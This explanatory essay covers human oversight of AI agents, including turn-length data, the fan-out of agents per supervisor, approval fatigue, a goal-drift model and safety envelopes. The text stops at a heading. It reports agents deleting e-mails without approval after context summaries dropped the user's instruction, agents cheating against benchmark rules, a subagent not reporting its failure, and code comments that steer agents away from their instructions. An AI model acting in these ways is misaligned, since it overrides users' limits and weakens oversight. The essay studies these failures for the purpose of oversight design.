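Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on complete sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message.

The researchers measured turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and has fallen somewhat since mid-January. The researchers suspect the fall is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday projects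 to more narrowly defined work.

Turn length is a rough measure of an agent's independence, because faster models shorten turns and harder tasks lengthen them. Turns grew longer smoothly, without a jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the growth came partly from users learning to trust the tool, not only from better models.

The company concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because METR's figure is in human hours, and an agent working five times as fast would finish the same task in about an hour. Few people would also want to leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time.

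The figures for Anthropic's own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

### Approving, interrupting and asking

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

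Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. Beginners check every action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. As users gain experience, they move from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer waits for approval, to level 7 or 8, where it acts and the person can look afterwards.

Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as the researchers note, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest from the start. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per minute. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long as beginners', both groups would interrupt equally often per minute of work.

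Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval for an action.

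In older supervisory control, an operator decides when to look at a dial, or an alarm goes off at a fixed limit. An AI agent that stops to ask questions partly decides when the person looks, which helps only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty. The researchers warn that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people check a smaller share of the work when the agent has more decisions to make.

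Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls a day would take about two irreversible actions. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgements too. Manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. It also couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

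The share of irreversible actions is low partly because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test a change before release and return to the old version if it fails. The figure is also based on each call separately, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many small steps.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

People often run several agents at once. Robotics researchers have studied the same problem since the early 2000s, and call the number of machines one person can supervise the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, relate it to neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention, and to the effort of dealing with it afterwards. If that effort takes a fixed interaction time,

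fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one agent works alone, the person can deal with as many others as fit into its neglect time. The total number of agents the person can supervise is the number of others plus one, for the first agent.

Agents also wait for people, either because the supervisor is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that this one needs help. Mary Cummings and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the model. In the simplest version, the denominator is interaction time plus waiting time.

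| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 60 seconds | None | 1.75 |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 |

When a turn lasts 45 seconds, the median, and needs a minute of attention afterwards, one person can't quite keep two agents busy. When turns last 45 minutes and each needs five minutes of attention, one person can keep ten agents busy, but only if the agents need help one after another. If all ten stop at once, the last one waits 45 minutes.

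A supervisor with ten agents is busy the whole time and gets to each one only every 50 minutes. The formula leaves out how much harm a mistake could do in that time.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. This can be longer than its neglect time, which is how long somebody should trust it without supervision. Turn lengths in Claude Code are closer to activity time, since an agent may run for 45 minutes before it stops even though its user ought to check it after ten. If each agent needs five minutes of attention at a time, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise at once, is 3 based on the ten-minute neglect time and 10 based on the 45-minute run.

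A supervisor may also misjudge how long a machine can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time the person thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models, which don't make this distinction, overestimated how many robots people could handle. A supervisor who trusts an agent too little checks it too early and has less time for the others, while one who trusts it too much leaves it running after it has gone wrong.

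Designers also have to choose how autonomous each robot should be and when that should change. Crandall and Cummings therefore proposed several kinds of measurement for teams of one operator and multiple robots.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case of one person supervising many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to the Financial Express article *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues drew on employment records, usage data, productivity figures, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

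Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the 80% as a share of the delays in sessions, which would be less time. Waiting time measured by the clock also includes nights. If an agent finishes at six in the evening and its user replies at nine the next morning, that counts as 15 hours of waiting, although nobody was at work.

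Agents would also wait a lot during office hours. If one person runs four agents that each work for 45 seconds and then need a minute of attention, the person gets back to each agent every four minutes. Each agent then works for 45 of every 240 seconds, or 19% of the time, and waits for the other 81%.

The two headline figures can be combined in two ways, depending on whether the six agent hours include waiting. If the six hours are all working time, and agents work for only 20% of a session, each employee hour corresponds to 30 hours of open sessions. Over a 40-hour week, that is 1,200 hours, or about seven sessions open day and night. If the six hours include waiting, agents work only 1.2 hours for each hour an employee works.

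Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Keeping them busy may not matter much, because an idle agent costs little and an overloaded supervisor misses things. In simulations of people supervising robots, teams with spare capacity could outperform those working at or near their maximum.

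Attention is scarce partly because agents write so much. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded with what the study calls meta-work, including setting up agents, monitoring them and building tools that show what they are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

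Engineers also made about 5.1 times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) per person in May 2026 as in December 2025. The researchers also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not, and the adopters' output rose sharply. But commits measure the amount of code, not its quality, and somebody has to supervise the additional changes.

Anthropic's staff are not typical, since they build the product and work at one of the companies that use agents most. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, so its sample is still limited to Anthropic's customers. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which fits the growth of meta-work.

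People outside Anthropic also use Claude Code heavily, averaging 20 hours a week in the company's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions. Researchers independent of Anthropic have begun to collect their own data on the product. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* links records of Claude Code turns to productivity data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

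Usage records show when people step in, but little about whether they understood what the agent was doing. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, examines this understanding through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team there tests how well coding agents do routine research tasks. It runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

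Passi and Singh describe three practices: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards.

An experiment with fruit flies showed the need for auditing. An agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by calculating an average for each fly and then for the group. Its results were within the accepted tolerance, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

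Auditing takes a lot of time, however. In a separate test, researchers asked five cooperating agents to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them all to check the two city names would take a person about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

Monitoring is harder still because the work keeps changing. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, relied on a few signs that the analysis still made sense. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on his graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But this check misses some errors. One programming language the agents use counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look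 plausible.

Steering has its own difficulty, which came up when the team discussed how much to tell the agent beforehand. With short instructions, the agent could choose a bad method. Detailed instructions would take a scientist a long time to write, and they supplied so much of the method that success showed little about the agent.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of its actions and have real control over them. In the products they observed, developers concentrated on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and did less to help people understand the system and observe its actions. The fly experiment supports their argument. A pause button would not have helped anyone who didn't know about the shortcut, and waiting for the agent to ask would not have worked either, because the agent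 didn't flag it.

Their evidence is a set of cases, without error rates. The scientists were also testing agents for faults, so they probably checked more carefully than people who only want a task done.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the abilities that supervisors need, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote the laboratory report, so the two are not independent.

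An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking for permission. After many routine requests, people stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

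Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which make careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but they present no evidence that it has happened in a deployed agent.

The paper is a review with no new data, and some of its support is indirect. For example, it cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from supervising an agent. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, many of whom worried about losing deeper coding skills. They also said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, and they have probably had less practice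 since.

The growth in automatic approval in Anthropic's usage data could come from approval fatigue or from growing, justified trust. The fall in interventions per session among Anthropic's staff could likewise come from better agents or from less careful supervisors. A Drexel University professor quoted by the business magazine Inc. Russia warns that when AI works reliably for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result.

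Experienced users interrupt almost twice as often per turn as beginners, which counts against the simplest version of the claim, that they have stopped paying attention. At least some of them are clearly watching. But users who interrupt may still miss what matters, and the researchers did not count the mistakes that users let through. The results also cover only a few months of use, while loss of skill may take years.

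Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The difference is real, but the growth of meta-work shows that people are adapting in some ways, by building tools that direct their attention.

Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues think people should have to approve every action an AI agent takes. Anthropic advises governments against requiring such approval because it would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to group related actions for review and save approval requests for consequential steps. They also recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks and regular practice without AI.

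One of their proposals could help settle the disagreement. Employers could plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A test with several hundred errors, divided between beginners and experienced users, could show whether experience makes people better at supervising or only changes how they do it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to rate their staff.

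## How far can an agent's goals drift between check-ins?

An employer can test a reviewer by planting an error in an agent's output, but only if the error is visible in a single piece of work. Sometimes every step looks sensible, but the agent ends up doing something nobody asked for.

Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a two-day meeting where staff from its two offices can get to know each other, for at most €20,000. The hotels in town are full, so the agent books one 60 kilometres away. Staff now need coaches, and the agent cancels the dinner to pay for them. Without a dinner there is little reason to stay overnight, so it shortens the meeting to one day. The second office is too far away for a day trip, so its staff will join by video. Each change follows from the one before, and the plan is within budget, but staff from the two offices will no longer meet in person.

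Goal drift is this kind of movement away from the goal somebody gave the agent. A check-in, where a person reviews the work and can redirect the agent, would have corrected it at any of the four changes, but only if the manager had compared the plan with the original request, because the video link is a small change from the previous version.

### How agents lose the original goal

In the example, the agent justified each change by its current plan rather than the company's request. Long tasks encourage this because agents usually break a goal into subgoals and work from those. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to detect as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. Many agents check their work before they declare it finished, but by then they may have put a lot of effort into the wrong thing.

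Agents also lose conditions when they summarise. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the agent's software typically has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent that had to suggest which e-mails to delete from an inbox. The user had told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was summarized, but afterwards it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted e-mails in two of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions.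 One summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may help explain why the reminder didn't always work.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on longer jobs. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software's instructions were explicitly to keep constraints. An agent working from a summary can't restore a rule that an earlier summary left out. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

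In 44 real programming sessions, the summaries lost about 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can see from its files what it has built, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Scores on the test tasks hardly depended on how often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had summarised, so a supervisor who checks only whether the work gets done wouldn't notice the missing rules. The lost rules didn't explain when agents began to cheat, because in these runs the cheating started before the first summary.

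Conditions can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a directing agent may summarise the user's task and give a second agent only part of it. The second agent then uses a tool with credentials that identify the software but not the user, so the tool may accept an action the user never authorised. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes requests that lack information the next agent needs, causing that agent to stall or ask for clarification. A supervisor can see when an agent stalls, but not when it guesses the missing information.

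Information also gets lost on its way back to the directing agent. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a directing agent told another to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The second agent failed but didn't report it, so the first kept sending it requests that hit the same obstacle. Telling agents to report such failures helped only a little.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates how these losses add up. If each handover has a 97% chance of preserving the user's intent, the chance of losing it is about 14% in a chain of five agents and about 26% in a chain of ten. The 97% is an assumption, and some losses matter far more than others. The proposed safeguard is to give no agent more authority than the one that delegated to it, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding but doesn't prevent it.

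### A simple model of drift

The numbers in this model are invented to show how drift depends on the number of revisions. Suppose a single number, the offset, measures how far the agent's current goal is from the original. Each revision shifts the goal by a random step with mean μ (the bias) and standard deviation σ. If the steps are independent, then after n revisions

expected offset = nμ

spread = σ√n

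The spread grows slowly because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose σ is 1 and the company tolerates an offset of 10 in either direction. Without bias, the standard deviation after n revisions is √n, so two standard deviations reach the limit when 2√n = 10, or after 25 revisions. About one agent in 20 would then be outside the limit.

Suppose that pressure to save money gives each revision a bias of 0.5. If a supervisor waited 20 revisions to check, the expected offset would reach the limit of 10, and about half of all agents would be outside it. Adding two standard deviations to the expected offset gives 0.5n + 2√n after n revisions, which passes 10 between the eighth and ninth revisions.

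If the agent revises its goal once a minute, a person has to check in every 25 minutes without bias and every eight minutes with it. If the agent works and revises ten times as fast, these intervals fall to two and a half minutes and 48 seconds. A supervisor with ten agents who gets to each one every 50 minutes would be far too late. But the intervals depend on how often the goal changes, so they stay the same if the agent works ten times as fast and still revises its goal once a minute.

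The manager also has to restore the original goal at each check-in. With the bias, eight revisions shift the goal by four on average, which looks acceptable to a manager who compares each report with the last one. After five such check-ins, the expected offset is 20, twice the limit.

The remedy is to have the agent compare its goal with the original at every revision and remove a fraction k of the offset:

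new offset = (1 − k) × old offset + step

The expected offset then levels off at μ/k, and the spread levels off at σ/√(1 − (1 − k)²). For k = 0.2, these limits are 2.5 and about 1.7. The table gives the expected offset plus two standard deviations, which only about 2% of agents would exceed.

| Revisions since the last check-in | No bias | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 0.5 with correction (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
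| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 5.8 |

Even k = 0.1 would keep this agent just within the limit, at about 9.6. A small correction at every revision therefore limits drift more than a complete correction every hour.

Roughly speaking, the navigation system in *NavHarness* (2026) follows a route description by setting itself one local goal at a time, such as reaching a yellow chair and then turning left. If it meets an unexpected staircase, it sets a new goal of returning to the corridor, but the original description limits what the new goal may be.

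An agent can correct its course only against a goal it still has, so if a summary drops a rule, k is zero for that rule. Wang and colleagues therefore used software to extract the user's conditions, store them separately and add them back after each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the conditions, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries, most of which came from fairly small models.

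### How well does the model fit?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted almost the same model to a rewriting task and to conversations in which language models played customers of a shop or an airline. They measured how much the language models' word choices differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on goal. The difference levelled off. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it by 6% to 12% on average.

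The fit assumes that the change from one turn to the next is a + bD, where D is the current difference. D then settles at −a/b, which corresponds to μ/k. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for a small Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for a larger one. For the larger model, b was close to −1, as it would be if D only varied randomly around a fixed level. So the results suggest that drift didn't build up over these short conversations, but they are weak evidence that anything was pulling the models back.

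The model of independent steps can't describe a sudden change. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how full the context window was. In the inbox experiment, the unauthorised deletions all came after the summary. Checking in after every summary or handover may therefore catch more problems than checking in at fixed intervals.

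It can also be impossible to measure every change on one scale. Spending €500 too much on the meeting is a small deviation, but it may not be possible to say how many such deviations equal two offices that never meet. A single measure also hides the difference between faults, as *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues. An agent may have lost the intention, or it may still have it but apply it to the wrong thing, such as protecting the files of the wrong client. Repeating "protect the client's files" would help an agent that had forgotten the instruction, but not one that had mixed up the clients.

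### Experiments on goal drift

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reported the first controlled tests. Agents managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. They then received news articles and stakeholder e-mails that pushed them towards the other goal without ordering them to switch. The drift score compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent without pressure put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal, and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2. The researchers ran every test with 20 random seeds.

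All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A more emphatic instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift considerably.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether an intermediate aim can replace the real one. The agents had to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, but in the hardest cases it kept a few shares it should have sold. Other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares. A supervisor who reviews only the agent's actions would miss these failures to sell.

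When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, agents drifted much less, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If they are right, the steps in the drift model aren't independent, because each one makes another in the same direction more likely.

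A year later, newer models did much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put them through the same share-trading test under pressure. All except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the original goal in every version of the test.

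The failures were often partial. In one version, agents spent new money on the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. So a company can't rely on an agent's resistance to pressure if the agent also reads a less reliable agent's history. The evidence on inheritance is narrow, though, because every model in the main pressure test took over from the same GPT-4o mini run. Most models recovered much better in a second setting, a simulated hospital emergency department.

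In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Each agent carried out 12 tasks in random order. In some runs, the program code contained comments in favour of the other value. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

At first, GPT-5 mini followed an instruction to favour speed, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs and adding the security checks that the comments called for. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly gave up instructions that went against privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy when the comments argued for useful data.

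In the drift model, these agents have a bias that depends on what they already favour. A supervisor can't assume that random errors will cancel out, or that a model that keeps following one instruction will also keep following the opposite one. All three models are small or fast, so larger ones may behave differently. But the comments are a realistic danger, because anyone who can edit the code could use them to steer the agent.

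### When does the user want the goal to change?

The drift scores measure whether an agent has left its assigned goal, not whether the new one is worse. Saebo and colleagues count GPT-5 mini's added security checks as drift, although many employers would welcome them. In Menon and colleagues' emergency department, agents were assigned to put insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. A supervisor still needs to know about such changes, because an agent that follows only instructions it agrees with is hard to direct.

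Some revision is part of doing the job. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) counts a revision as drift when it no longer serves the overall objective. An agent fixing a login fault is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries. By this test, booking a hotel outside town is a refinement and replacing one office's visit with a video link is drift. Cancelling the dinner is harder to classify, since people would probably have talked to each other there.

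An agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence is adapting, while one that acts on a misreading of the commander's intent has drifted. The two may look the same from the outside. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls distinguishing them an open problem with no standard test.

Experimenters get around this problem with tests whose right answer they know. In the share-trading tests, the two goals require opposite purchases. Saebo and colleagues used a text search to detect every broken instruction, then had a language model look for signs that the agent had broken it on purpose. Without pressure, some agents increasingly failed to follow an instruction to put passwords in the code, but the language model found little sign of intent, so these were probably mistakes. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's drift in one test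 came largely from an unclear instruction. It followed the goal once the instruction made clear that the budget included money tied up in existing shares.

In other tests, the user's goal does change. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a program determines what a simulated user wants and when that changes, so the experimenters know the true goal at every step. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares each task with a version in which the user adds, replaces or withdraws requests. Agents did worse when the user changed course. Their performance fell much less in a control conversation with the same number of turns, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. One common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong field. These agents had the opposite problem to drift, because the user's goal changed and they didn't fully follow the change.

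*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can keep a goal over a long job. Agents built 108 computer games from scratch, averaging about 1,000 model calls per game. The researchers examined the development logs and found that the agents rarely lost track of the goal. The models were much newer than those in the drift experiments and included GPT-6 Astra.

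However, the conditions favoured the agents. Each game had a written specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words with a list of acceptance criteria, whereas the company that wanted a meeting wrote one sentence. Nobody was pressing for a different game either. Keeping the goal didn't guarantee success, as even the best set-up scored only 64.7 out of 100 for working functions.

In the drift model, the correction should not be too strong, because some adaptation is wanted. With k = 1, the agent would return to the original plan at every revision even though the hotels in town are full, so the company would have no meeting. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a fast loop that keeps the agent on its goal and a slower one that revises the goal only when the fast loop's corrections keep failing. Mixing the two jobs leads to either rigidity or uncontrolled drift. The proposal is close to the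 condition that only the slow layer may change the target, but it lets the agent run the slow loop itself.

If the company keeps control of the slow loop, the agent first tries other hotels in town and other ways to save money. If nothing works, it asks whether the company would prefer a later date or a hotel 60 kilometres away.

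## Can machines supervise on a person's behalf?

An agent that asks its manager about the hotel 60 kilometres away has to recognise that the question matters. A company can rely less on that judgement if a second machine watches the first, stops it when something looks wrong and calls a person. The second machine works as fast as the first, so the person doesn't have to keep up with the first. Aerospace engineers already use such arrangements for machines whose limits they can calculate.

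### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple backup. The complex controller performs well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. A decision module monitors the system and switches control to the backup when the complex controller is about to make the system unsafe. Engineers need to certify only the backup and the decision module in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

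In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use "run-time assurance" for the wider family of methods that check a controller's commands while it runs and replace or alter the unsafe ones. The controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. The check doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex, because it depends only on what the commands would do.

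The decision module has to act while the backup can still help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall. If the car can brake at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The safe region is therefore smaller than the collision-free region, and its size depends on the backup, in this case the brakes.

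In the simplest version, the module calculates where the next command would take the car. It lets the command through if the car could still stop from there, and brakes otherwise. With ten checks a second, it starts braking between 25 and 27 metres from the wall. A driver who was reading and needed 2.15 seconds to respond would have to hear an alarm 68 metres from the wall.

Engineers can work out the safe region beforehand, or they can have the computer simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. The region is hard to find, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats finding it as the main constraint on Simplex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance if the system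 checks each recovery plan during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

### The fighter that pulls up by itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot. Fighter pilots can faint in a tight turn or lose their sense of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

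The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

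The designers of the automatic recovery system made doing no harm their first priority, not interfering with the pilot their second, and preventing collisions their third. To find out when a recovery would be a nuisance, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The machine therefore takes over only when the pilot has almost no time left to respond.

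Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying or switch the system off. The system also doesn't act when its monitors find a fault in equipment it depends on. Boeing's MCAS lacked such protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the off switch helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, and one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

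In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the danger from another aircraft and radioed him three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and no one else could carry out the order. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

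The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved since AGCAS entered service in 2014. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, accepted only one of the three F-22 saves, while the Air Force Safety Center counted them all. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

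The count of twelve saves in seven and a half years is plausible for the F-16. The US Air Force had 34 such crashes, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, compared with 1.6 saves a year, and only about two-thirds of F-16s had the system by 2022. The comparison is rough because the fleet has changed since the 1990s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. A count of saves can't confirm that, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

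### Envelopes for AI agents

An operating envelope is the set of actions or states within which a machine may act without asking. An AI agent's envelope could cover situations in which somebody can still undo what it has done, just as a car's could cover those in which it can still stop. The shop that could re-enter only two hours' worth of orders could let an agent change its database freely while the latest backup was less than two hours old. Once the backup was older than that, the agent would have to make a new one or ask before changing anything.

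An agent's backup is usually simpler than an aircraft's, because the agent can stop and wait. But stopping is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave half of them with each provider. To prevent this, the envelope would have to require the agent to copy all the records before deleting any.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing the envelope as a separate specification. It lists the agents, tools and data that make up an application, the points at which a person must approve something, and how far the agents may change the arrangement themselves. Software outside the agents enforces these rules, so they hold even if an agent misunderstands them. Their prototype demonstrates some of the mechanisms.

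### Automatic approval

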